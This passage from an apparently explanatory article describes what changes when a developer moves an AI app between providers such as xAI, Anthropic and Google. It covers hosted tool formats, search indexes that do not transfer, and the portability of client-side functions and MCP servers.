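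Moving to Anthropic or Google takes more work because the developer has to rewrite the code that builds requests and reads responses. Anthropic's native format puts a version date in each tool's name, such as `web_search_20260318`, and its API can pause a long search until the program sends the unfinished answer back. Google's file search uses `file_search_store_names` to choose an index and returns the answer as a list of steps.

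A framework such as Strands Agents can hide many differences between models, but not between their built-in tools. Its example for Grok imports web search, X search and code execution from xAI's own library, so a developer switching to another company's model would have to change that part of the code.

#### What doesn't move

An index built by one company doesn't work with another's search tool. A developer who switches suppliers has to upload the original files again and wait for the new supplier to process them. Downloading 10 GiB from an xAI collection costs $2, so it is simpler to keep the originals elsewhere from the start.

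Stored conversations and encrypted reasoning don't transfer either, so the new model gets only the visible questions and answers that the program has saved.

Client-side functions and MCP servers are easier to move between suppliers than hosted tools. If a developer writes a function called `search_contracts`, Grok, GPT, Claude and Gemini can all call it, and only the format of the request changes. The developer loses some of the convenience of hosted tools, so this approach makes most sense for the parts of an app that would be hardest to replace. The investment firm, for example, could keep its document index on its own servers and use the current supplier's web search, which every rival also offers.
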